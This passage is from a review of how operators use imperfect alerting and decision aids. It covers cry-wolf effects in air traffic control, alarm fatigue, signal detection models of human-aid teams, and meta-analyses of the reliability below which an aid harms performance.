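| Checking during silence | NPV | −0.90 | 2 | 20 |

The slope of 0.74 means that unchecked compliance rose by about 7.4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in PPV. Checking fell as PPV rose. The lines for compliance and checking cross at a PPV of about 70%, above which people were more likely to follow an alert blindly than to check it.

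The compliance and reliance slopes did not differ significantly (*p* = .37), so the pooled data don't show that people were more sensitive to one kind of error. A 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey suggested that they were. According to Schuler's account, cutting the PPV from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by about a quarter, and a smaller cut in the NPV, from 98% to 93%, reduced unchecked reliance by the same amount.

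The evidence on checking is much weaker than the evidence on compliance, because it comes from only two or three articles. The point where the two lines cross is also uncertain, because the lines come from partly different sets of experiments. Under the cost rule, the right point to stop checking depends on how much time or effort a look takes and how serious an error is, so an average over tasks that differ in these respects is a poor guide to any one of them.

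The slopes can't show whether individuals matched their responses to the PPV. If each person followed an all-or-none policy but switched at a different PPV, the average response rate would still rise gradually. Schuler also pooled behaviour over whole sessions, although his own experiment found that people's behaviour changes as they gain experience. He left out response times, so the meta-analysis covers how often people respond but not how quickly.

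People don't always adjust to the PPV so smoothly. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes for hazards with the help of sound cues. In one experiment the aid's only errors were misses, and in the next it also gave false alarms. When there were false alarms, participants ignored the cues from both the more reliable aid and the less reliable one.

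### Working air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller who ignores a true alert may let two aircraft collide, whereas a laboratory volunteer usually loses at most some points. Investigators have attributed some mid-air collisions partly to the cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in recordings of real traffic.

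They examined aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and when. They judged 45% of the alerts false, with a range from 28% to 58% across centres. The PPV was therefore 55% overall and between 42% and 72% at individual centres. (A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives 497 alerts from five facilities and a false share of 47%.)

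If false alerts made controllers complacent, those at centres with more false alerts should have responded to true alerts more slowly or ignored more of them. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Good performance would also leave more alerts unanswered at these centres, since controllers who answered every true alert and no false ones would leave 28% unanswered at the centre with the lowest rate of false alerts and 58% at the centre with the highest.

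Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they were already watching both aircraft on radar and could see the conflict develop. The alert was a backup to their own judgement, and they could check it against the radar display. Manzey's volunteers stopped ignoring alarms under these conditions. By the cost rule, checking is also always worthwhile when the PPV is at least 42% and a collision is possible.

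The result applies less well to a soldier who has not yet seen the target. When a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers tended to rely more on the alerting system, waiting for it to warn them, but to comply less, being less ready to act on the warning. A camouflaged tank at the edge of a sensor image may be closer to this case than to two labelled aircraft on a radar screen. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software, but suggested modifying the system to help with hard-to-visualize conflicts.

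The study also can't rule out a rare but disastrous lapse. About 270 of the alerts were true. If controllers ignored one true alert in 500 because of earlier false ones, there would be a better than even chance that the sample contained no such case. With only five facilities to compare, a modest link between false alerts and delays would also be hard to detect.

Other air traffic data show how common unnecessary alerts are but provide less evidence about the cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, based partly on how often controllers responded.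 This estimate can't be used to test for the cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance.

The PPV can be far lower than at the centres that Wickens and colleagues studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined a system in West Africa that gave 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, for a PPV of 0.6%. Under the cost rule, checking an alert would still be worthwhile if missing a conflict were more than about 157 times as bad as a needless look, which is surely true of a possible collision. Controllers who learned to ignore these alerts would therefore be making an understandable mistake. But with only two true alerts, researchers could hardly measure whether controllers had learned to ignore them.

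### Nurses and security analysts

The evidence that professionals ignore alerts seems stronger for hospital alarms. In one study covered by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many of those alarms signalled a real danger to a patient.

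Observed responses have a similar problem. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive care nurses handled alarms before and after they received an alarm management manual. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Ineffective responses included responding late, silencing the alarm and ignoring it, so the figures don't separate delayed responses from missing ones. The nurses were busiest in the morning, when most of the alarms occurred, so workload may explain some of the ineffective responses.

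Computer security gives a more extreme case. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the analysts who monitor networks for attacks, cites measurements from one large organization where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that PPV, checking every alert is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least about 10,000 times as harmful as checking an alert needlessly. Some attacks may well be that harmful, but analysts can't check every alert if there are too many to get through in a working day.

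The survey defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision. It measures ignored alerts more directly than a response rate does, because it doesn't count alerts that an analyst checked and dismissed. But a high rate could mean that analysts no longer believe the alerts or have run out of time. More staff would help if time is short, but analysts who no longer believe the alerts need an aid with a higher PPV or a good reason to keep checking.

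## How much of an aid's information operators use

An operator who gave an aid's cues the right weight would never do worse with the aid than without it, because they would ignore useless cues and benefit from informative ones. Yet students in the gauge experiment were less accurate with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid. An aid can reduce accuracy only if people give its cues the wrong weight, or if the cues take up attention and time that people need to look for targets themselves.

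The students in the gauge study also had to control a joystick, so either cause could explain their results. To isolate how people weight the aid's information, experimenters show them one image at a time, with no other task and no deadline, and compare their accuracy to the best accuracy possible with that aid.

### The best a person and an aid can do together

Suppose that a person and an aid make independent errors, so that a rock that fools the aid is no more likely than any other rock to fool the person. If they pool all their evidence and weigh it ideally, their joint sensitivity follows the rule applied earlier to the traffic alerts:

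d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²)

A person with a d′ of 1 who works without an aid is right 69% of the time when half the images contain a target. The aids in the table are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to miss a target as to raise a false alarm on an empty image, so an aid's d′ is 2*z*(reliability).

| Aid's reliability | Aid's d′ | Ideal team's d′ | Best d′ with a yes/no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
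| 60% | 0.51 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 85% | 2.07 | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| 96% | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.50 |

The last column is lower because the formula assumes that the person receives the aid's full evidence. But a box is either there or not, and it looks the same around an obvious tank as around a doubtful one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated that a person and a binary aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of at most about 1.3, compared with 1.41 from the formula. They found that the pair gains most when the person and the aid are about equally good.

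To reach the ceiling, the person has to shift β according to the aid's output, as in the friend-or-foe example. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best β is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV after a cue and NPV ÷ (1 − NPV) when there is no cue. For the 85% aid, these values are 0.18 and 5.7. With the 96% aid, the shift is so large that the person should agree with the aid almost every time, and looking at the image themselves adds practically nothing.

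Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how giving a cue the wrong weight affects accuracy. Too much weight moves people's accuracy toward that of the aid alone, and too little moves it toward their unaided accuracy. Someone who always followed the 60% aid would fall from 69% correct to 60%. Ignoring that aid would lower accuracy by only a point or two, but ignoring the 96% aid would lower it by 27 points.

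### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent if the person and the aid look at the same picture. A camouflage net that hides a tank from the software may hide it from the aviator too. If *r* is the correlation between their evidence, taken separately over images with and without a target, the ideal becomes

d′(team) = √[(d′(human)² + d′(aid)² − 2*r* d′(human) d′(aid)) ÷ (1 − *r*²)]

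For a person and an aid who both have a d′ of 1, the team's d′ falls from 1.41 when *r* is 0 to 1.15 when *r* is 0.5, and to 1 when *r* is 1. If one is much less sensitive than the other, a lower correlation removes the gain. With the 85% aid, the person in the example contributes nothing once *r* reaches 0.48. An aid that uses a different sensor from the operator's is therefore more useful than an equally accurate one that works from the operator's own screen.

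*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) examined data on people and software classifying everyday images. Pairs whose errors had a correlation below a calculated threshold gained 4.2% on average from working together, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

An ideal operator loses nothing through shared errors, because they would discount the evidence they already had. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses an operator who instead treats the software's judgement as independent. In the paper's model, people and software draw on a common pool of clues, so this operator counts the shared clues twice. A cue that contains real information can then make the operator less accurate.

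The harm from double-counting alone seems to be small. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 uses an aid with a d′ of 1 and already has every clue the aid has. In the version of the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simply adding the two sets of evidence lowers the person's d′ to 1.89 and their accuracy from 84% to 83%. The paper's equations imply that double-counting alone can't lower a person's unaided d′ by more than about 6%. In the gauge experiment, though, the group with the false-alarm-prone aid had a d′ 33% below the unaided group's.

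### Blue and orange dots

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to using an aid ideally. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The majority colour made up only about 52% of each image. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. The aid's answer appeared a second before the image. The experimenters told participants how reliable the aid was, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

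The aid raised average accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. Participants would have reached 93% by copying it.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how two partners might reach a joint decision. The table pools the three experiments and lists the models from highest to lowest predicted d′.

| Model | How the pair decides | Participants' d′ compared with the prediction |
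|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average both partners' strength of evidence, with more weight on the better partner | 1.00 lower |
| Uniform weighting | Average both with equal weight | 0.92 lower |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person shifts β by the ideal amount after each yes or no from the aid | 0.69 lower |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both partners judge "no" | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | The better partner makes every decision | 0.29 lower |
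| Probability matching | On disagreements, follow the aid as often as it is right (93%) | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | On disagreements, toss a coin | 0.27 higher |

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, which the top two models require. Participants did no better with the number than without it.

Probability matching came closest, but participants were probably not doing it, because following the aid in 93% of disagreements would have made them lean much further towards its answers than they did. After each cue, their readiness to answer "orange" moved in the right direction, but by about half the ideal amount. This "sluggish beta" was seen earlier in soldiers judging friend from foe.

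The data fitted another account equally well, in which each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements and that share varies evenly across people from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley think the sluggish shift is more plausible, because it would be odd for people to have no common tendency. With a sluggish shift, people overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas with fixed deferral their confidence makes no difference. A participant of average ability whose only shortfall was making half the ideal shift would be correct about 92% or 93% of the time, so differences between people, or less careful looking when the aid was present, may account for some of the loss.

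McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported the same pattern with an aid that had a d′ of 3, and also compared aided people with pairs of people. The pairs came much closer to their ideal performance than the aided people did to theirs. Human partners can tell each other how sure they are, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the aid also gave an estimate of its certainty. Two people are often about equally good, which makes giving both equal weight correct, but doing the same with an aid much better than the person wastes a lot of information.

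### Ironic efficiency

The 2017 experiments used a single level of reliability, so they could not show whether people adjust to better and worse aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the task with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's d′. Efficiency, meaning how close people came to the best possible performance with their aid, fell as reliability rose, from nearly ideal with the 60% aid to poor with the 96% aid.

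Bartlett and McCarley call this ironic because people appear to be most skilled at using the least useful aid. This happens because a nearly useless aid should get almost no weight, so people who give every aid too little weight are almost right about that one. In the earlier example, a person with a d′ of 1 who ignored all three aids would reach 89% of the ideal team's d′ with the 60% aid, 43% with the 85% aid and 27% with the 96% aid.

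People were still more accurate with the good aids than with the poor one, so low efficiency is no reason to prefer a worse aid. But improving the software from 85% to 96% will improve the operator's decisions by less than the formula predicts.

In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues varied task difficulty as well as the aid's reliability, with 127 participants. Performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should rely more on an aid when they can see less themselves, but these participants didn't increase their reliance enough. This is discouraging for target cueing, because armies want aids mostly for targets that soldiers find hard to see.

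### Too much weight and too little in the same data

An operator who treats all aids alike will rely too much on poor ones and too little on good ones. This effect is easy to calculate with the coin-flip model, because if a coin toss settles every disagreement between operator and aid, their joint accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies. The table again assumes an operator who is right 69% of the time alone.

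| Aid's reliability | Correct with a coin toss on disagreements | Correct with the best use of a yes/no cue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.6% | 70.5% |
| 85% | 77.1% | 85.5% |
| 96% | 82.6% | 96.0% |

With the 60% aid, this habit makes the person perform worse than they did alone. With the other two aids it helps, but the person would do even better by copying the aid. An experimenter would therefore conclude that people trust aids too much after testing only the poor aid, or too little after testing only the good ones.

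The two can also appear with a single aid, depending on what the experimenter counts. Accepting wrong cues is taken as a sign of automation bias, but even an ideal user of the 85% aid would accept about 89% of its false cues, because most cues are right and the user can't tell which are false. A person who made half the ideal shift would accept 64% of the false cues, about twice the 31% of empty images they would call targets when unaided. They would seem to be following the aid blindly, although they are giving it too little weight. Their overall accuracy would be 83%, two points below the aid's own.

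(All these figures treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a false alarm is worse, what looks like underuse may be sensible caution, as with the soldiers judging friend from foe.)

Operators generally underuse aids, but there are exceptions. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. Participants mostly gave the cue too little weight. When the cue was highly accurate, however, they seemed to stop listening closely and relied more on the cue, even though the sound alone was still the better evidence. The loss in that condition came partly from reduced attention, which a model based only on how people weight the two sources doesn't include.

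### From dots to baggage and faces

The evidence suggests that people use an aid less well when they search a scene than when they judge coloured dots, although searching is the more natural task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of luggage with the help of a 93% reliable aid. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip model, the least efficient in the comparison. The three experiments varied how common knives were, how sure participants could be of what the target looked like, and whether the aid's answer came before the image, but none of these changes made much difference.

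The baggage aid gave its answer as text and did not mark a place in the bag. A target cueing aid marks a location, which may help in a way the formula leaves out, because directing a person's eyes can improve the person's own evidence. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people looked for one longer line among sixteen, arranged in four groups. A cue helped them only when it indicated which group to look at. A location cue also seems to have improved the evidence of the soldiers who identified cued figures better than uncued ones. The baggage result is therefore a fair guide to how much weight people give an aid's answer, but it probably underestimates how much a location cue can help them search.

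In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. People helped by face-recognition software consistently did worse than the software alone, and their performance was again closest to that of the least efficient models.

Kong and colleagues found underuse in a different setting when they reanalysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the models' information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people who used it. Kong and colleagues estimate that the best level of trust would add about 2.6 points with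 GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama, which matches the pattern of ironic efficiency. They acknowledge that their estimate simplifies by treating a whole conversation as a single number that people add to their own evidence.

### Why people hold back

Participants in the dot experiments knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and saw the outcome of every trial, so ignorance of its accuracy can't be the whole explanation. One of the three experiments added points for correct answers, which made no clear difference. The arithmetic isn't too hard either, since uniform weighting doesn't require calculating whether the person or the aid is better, and it would have come within 0.08 of the ideal d′. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering the aid's rating.

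In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants responded too little to an AI system's predictions, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they underrated the system. They also put in less effort when the system was confident. If soldiers are similar, showing them how often they are wrong without an aid might do more to correct their underuse of it than telling them that it is accurate.

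Another approach, examined in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), is to have a person and the software decide separately and a second person settle any disagreement, rather than ask one person to weigh the aid's advice. If both people are right 69% of the time and all errors are independent, the scheme gives 84% correct with the 85% aid, compared with 77% if a coin toss settled disagreements. With the 96% aid it gives only 89%, because the person who settles disagreements is much less accurate than the software. The scheme also requires a second operator.

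## The reliability below which an aid does harm

Operators sometimes do worse with a poor aid than with none, so there should be some reliability at which an aid stops harming their performance and starts to help. Researchers call this the break-even reliability, and the value they quote most often is 0.70, from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*.

### How Wickens and Dixon reached 0.70

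Wickens and Dixon collected experiments that met four conditions. Participants could see all the raw information the aid used. The experiment compared work with an imperfect aid to work without one. The report gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Participants knew, from training or at least a warning, that the aid made mistakes, so the estimate doesn't cover operators who believe an aid is perfect until it first fails.

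The experiments supplied 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Wickens and Dixon gave each one a score.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Significantly better with the aid than without it |
| 0 | No significant difference |
| −1 | Significantly worse with the aid than without it |
| 2 | Significantly better than with another aid that already beat no aid |
| −2 | Significantly worse than with another aid that was already worse than no aid |

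They then fitted a straight line to predict the scores from the aid's reliability. Scores rose with reliability, and the line crossed zero at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

Accounts differ on how many studies this involved. The review's abstract counts 20, while Rein and colleagues, who re-examined the data, count 16. (Their own lists of nine studies kept and eight dropped add up to 17.)

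A more serious weakness of the scoring is that statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. Suppose an aid lowers performance by half a standard deviation, and an experimenter tests 16 people with it and 16 without. The chance of a significant result is a little over one in four, so this harmful aid would usually score 0. In the data that Rein and colleagues assembled, Wickens and Dixon's method would give a 1 to a significant benefit of 0.43 standard deviations and a 0 to a non-significant benefit of 1.06.

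Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised a review in another field for using statistical significance to score and select its results. They argue that such selection exaggerates effects. This criticism applies only partly to Wickens and Dixon, who kept non-significant results as zeros. But those zeros combine slight harm, slight benefit and no effect, and the point where the line crosses zero depends partly on how many people the experimenters recruited.

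### The reanalysis with effect sizes

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2012. The agency was considering whether to show warnings from its conflict-prediction software on controllers' main radar display, and wanted to know how accurate the software had to be. The analysts kept the four conditions but replaced the scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They added three studies to the nine they kept, which gave 34 comparisons from 12 studies. (*Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance* (2013) is a conference version of the same work, so it isn't a further check on the result.)

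The fitted line was

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 4.64 ÷ 7.11, or 0.65. To see how uncertain that figure was, the analysts drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons and refitted the line to each. The 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 0.39 to 0.72. The agreement with 0.70 is less reassuring than it looks, because three quarters of the studies in the reanalysis had also been in the original.

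Reliability explained 24% of the variation in effects. Individual results lie about 1.6 standard deviations from the line, the same difference the line predicts for a 22-point change in reliability. At a reliability of 80%, for instance, the line predicts a large benefit (*d* = 1.05), but the two comparisons at that level gave −0.33 and −0.02. The interval from 0.39 to 0.72 describes the uncertainty in the average line. For a particular task, the reliability at which an aid neither helps nor harms can fall well outside that interval.

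Two comparisons strongly influenced the slope. Both came from a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002), in which a 95% reliable aid produced effects of 5.78 and 6.46. Without them, the line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.62 and explains 13% of the variation.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether other measures of the aid's accuracy predicted its benefit.

| Measure of the aid | Correlation with benefit | *p* |
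|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.49 | .003 |
| Hit rate | 0.18 | .35 |
| False-alarm rate | −0.41 | .06 |
| PPV | 0.18 | .34 |

The correlation for false alarms depended on four extreme comparisons. When the analysts removed them, it changed from −0.41 to +0.42, which would suggest that false alarms help people. Hit rate and PPV may still matter to operators despite their weak results, because each measure leaves out one kind of error. For example, an aid that catches only a fifth of all faults has a perfect PPV if it never gives a false alarm.

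### Where the harm comes from

Nine of the 34 effects were negative. All nine came from the 2006 unmanned aircraft study by Dixon and Wickens and the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, two studies by the same research group that used similar tasks. Only four of the nine were statistically significant, all with aids that were 60% or 64% reliable. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the other ten studies alone would give no crossing point, since none of them found harm.

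Participants in both of those studies did several tasks at once. When the 34 comparisons are split by number of tasks, the lines fitted to the two groups are very different.

| | Aided task only | Several tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19 | 15 |
| Average reliability of the aid | 84% | 68% |
| Smallest and largest effect | 0.13 and 6.46 | −2.37 and 0.97 |
| Median effect | 1.07 | −0.33 |
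| Correlation between reliability and effect | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Reliability at which the line crosses zero | none | 0.77 |

When people had no other task, every aid in the data helped at least a little, and how much it helped hardly depended on its reliability. Much of the pooled line's slope therefore arises because experimenters happened to give less reliable aids to busier people.

Workload alone may not be enough to explain the harm. Three other studies also gave participants several tasks and found no harm, even though some of their aids were only 67% or 70% reliable. The correlation of 0.49 is based on 15 comparisons and isn't quite significant. Monitoring gauges while flying may differ from other multi-task work in features such as spoken alerts and a needle that was easy to check unaided.

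Search tasks gave the opposite result at similar levels of reliability. In a 2001 experiment by Galster and colleagues, a 67% reliable cueing aid improved visual search by 2.89 and 3.23 standard deviations in two comparisons. In St. John and Manes's experiment, a 75% reliable aid improved it by 1.02 and 1.84 standard deviations, although 77% of the aid's cues were false. These experiments most resemble target cueing, but their tasks were artificial and the participants had no other work.

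The reanalysis contains very little military target cueing. The studies that Rein and colleagues dropped for lack of a usable baseline comparison include Yeh and Wickens's 2001 journal article, in which people searched terrain for hidden targets, and Maltz and Shinar's 2003 study of cued target acquisition. The closest remaining study is Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's combat identification experiment, with benefits of 0.75 at 75% reliability and 1.59 at 88%. The exclusions also removed most of the evidence of harm. Five of Wickens and Dixon's studies had found a significant loss with an aid, and three of those had no direct comparison with a baseline.

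The type of error can matter as much as the number of errors. In the gauge experiment, where both imperfect aids were 60% reliable, the false-alarm-prone aid had effects of −2.23 and −2.37, and the miss-prone one −1.01 and 0.37. No single break-even reliability can describe both aids. But in the unmanned aircraft study, the two types of aid did about equal harm at 64% reliability, with averages of −0.60 and −0.56. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, also found no evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses with a 95% reliable aid for baggage screening. An aid that accurate makes few errors of either kind, so participants had less to react to.

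### The same reliability, counted in different ways

One aid in the reanalysis, used by Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) in a simulated air traffic task, was 95% reliable but found only 40% of the targets. Its PPV was also 40%. Together, these figures imply that about 4% of cases contained a target, so an aid that never gave a cue would have been about 96% reliable. The aid Hitchcock and colleagues used improved performance by 0.43 and 0.50 standard deviations, less than St. John and Manes's 75% reliable aid did.

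The two aids were closer in sensitivity than in reliability, with a d′ of about 1.6 for the 95% aid and 1.35 for the 75% one. But a break-even point based on d′ wouldn't be universal either. A better aid in the Hitchcock study, with a d′ of about 3.2, gave benefits of 0.72 and 0.89, while St. John and Manes's better aid, with a d′ of 3.3, gave benefits of around 6. This is partly because Cohen's *d* divides the benefit by the spread between participants, so the same gain looks much larger in a task where everyone performs alike.

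The experiments also differ in whether they count correct silences as successes. According to Rein and colleagues, some studies reported none, and in others they made up as much as 95% of all cases. The unmanned aircraft study seems to be one that counted none, since its hit rates and PPVs reproduce the stated 64% only if

reliability = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

If half the periods in that study had been free of failures, and the aids' silence in them had counted as correct, the false-alarm-prone aid would have been 74% reliable and the miss-prone aid 81%. Some published figures count correct silence and others don't, so anyone who compares an aid with the published break-even point has to know which method applies.

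The agency ran into this problem with its own software. On the Chicago traffic, the software's reliability was well above every estimate of the break-even point if correct silences counted, and well below every estimate if they didn't.

### The operator's own accuracy

An aid that is right 75% of the time has more to offer someone who is right 60% of the time than someone who is right 95% of the time. A simple model shows how this affects the break-even point. Suppose a person making yes/no decisions is right in a share *p* of cases alone, and the aid is right in a share *R*. When the two agree, the aid changes nothing. When they disagree, the person follows the aid in a share *w* of cases, whatever the strength of their own evidence. Then

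accuracy with the aid = *p* + *w*(*R* − *p*)

The person breaks even when the aid's reliability, *R*, equals their own accuracy without it, *p*, however often they follow the aid and whether or not the two tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who is right 69% of the time alone breaks even with an aid that is right 69% of the time, and an expert who is right 93% of the time does worse with any aid less accurate than that.

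The formula also implies that such a person should always follow the aid if it is more accurate than they are and never if it is less accurate, rather than using it some of the time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes from a similar analysis that considering advice is worthwhile only for users who can tell when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. It adds that an aid may still be useful for the information it provides apart from its advice, as when a box shows a soldier where to look.

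Most people can tell to some extent when their own evidence is strong. The next table includes people who correctly weigh the aid's answer against that evidence, except that they believe every aid is 85% or 95% reliable. It assumes that half the images contain a target, that misses and false alarms are equally likely and equally bad, and that the person and the aid err independently.

| Person's accuracy alone | Break-even if they follow the aid in a fixed share of disagreements | Break-even if they treat every aid as 85% reliable | Break-even if they treat every aid as 95% reliable |
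|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| 84% | 84% | 69% | 77% |
| 93% | 93% | 70% | 80% |

Several of these values are close to 0.70, which may be a coincidence. The break-even point ranges from 66% to 93% depending on the person's skill and how they use the aid. In this model, someone who makes only half the ideal shift in readiness, as participants did in the experiments with coloured dots, has no break-even point, because any aid that does better than chance helps them a little.

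Skilled operators also have less to gain. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, gives formulas for the best possible performance with a yes/no aid, which depends on the base rate, the person's unaided d′, and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. Under the assumptions of the table above, a 70% reliable aid could improve accuracy by at most about 5.5 percentage points for a person who is right 69% of the time alone, and about 0.7 points for a person who is right 93% of the time. If the aid also takes some of the more accurate person's attention, they can easily end up worse off.

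This helps explain the gauge experiment, in which students without an aid were already right about 93% of the time. Rein and colleagues raise the same concern about air traffic controllers, who detect conflicts so well that even an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable might hinder them. Most participants in the 12 studies were not experts in their tasks, so the pooled estimate may be too low for experts.

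The break-even point is a useful warning even if its exact value is uncertain. Wickens and Colcombe, who cite the 2007 review but put the threshold at about 0.75, point out that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold when they would do better to ignore it. To find out whether that will happen with a particular aid, a designer would have to measure how well the intended operators do the task with and without it while also handling their other duties.

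### Several results from one experiment

The 34 comparisons aren't all independent. The unmanned aircraft study supplied six of them and three other studies supplied four each, often by measuring accuracy and speed in the same participants. A participant who does badly with an aid can lower both results. Rein and colleagues resampled individual comparisons as if they were independent, which probably makes their interval too narrow.

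Averaging each study's results into a single point gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The correlation between reliability and benefit then falls from 0.49 to 0.27, which is far from significant with 12 studies, and the fitted line crosses zero benefit at a reliability of about 0.53. Resampling whole studies is another option, but about 11% of the samples would include neither of the two studies that found harm, so their crossing points would be pure extrapolation.

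Averaging is a harsh test, though, because it discards the comparisons that six of the studies made between better and worse aids on the same task.

| Task | Less reliable aid: average effect | More reliable aid: average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | 64%: −0.58 | 80%: −0.18 |
| Air traffic control | 67%: 0.07 | 75%: 0.49 |
| Driving | 71%: 1.07 | 96%: 1.69 |
| Combat identification | 75%: 0.75 | 88%: 1.59 |
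| Artificial visual search | 75%: 1.43 | 95%: 6.12 |
| Detecting rare targets | 95%: 0.47 | 98%: 0.81 |

The more reliable aid did better in all six comparisons, so reliability does matter when the task stays the same, although the two aids in the air traffic study also made different kinds of error. But the tasks start from very different levels. Extending a line through the unmanned aircraft results would put the break-even point for that task at a reliability of about 0.87, while the last four rows show no sign of a break-even point. Reliability is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two aids will help more on a given task, but it doesn't predict well whether an aid will do harm on a new task.

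### What later syntheses measure

No later synthesis has produced a better estimate of the break-even point, because most have measured something else. Schuler and Yang (2022), in *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, combined 68 data points from eight publications to measure how often people followed an aid without checking it. People did so 45% of the time after alerts and 64% of the time when the aid was silent. The larger meta-analysis in Schuler's dissertation measured the same outcome. Schuler and Yang included only experiments whose participants did not look at the raw information, so the data can't show whether those people would have done better relying on their own eyes.

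Medical trials compare performance with and without an aid on real patients. *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports on a review of 49 randomised trials, 39 of them on colorectal cancer. The AI software increased the detection of adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, by 22%, but made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. These figures measure the benefit of current software but don't relate it to the software's error rate.

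The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the software alone and the two together. The statistical model grouped effects from the same experiment to account for their dependence, whereas Rein and colleagues had treated repeated data points as independent.

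People with software did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Break-even reliability depends on the comparison with people alone. Whether to use an aid or hand the decision over to it is a separate question, because an aid can improve people's performance and still do better without them.

Vaccaro and colleagues also divided the results by whether the people or the software performed better alone. When the people were better, the software still improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. This counts against the simple model above, in which an aid less accurate than its user always does harm. People in these experiments must have followed the software more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

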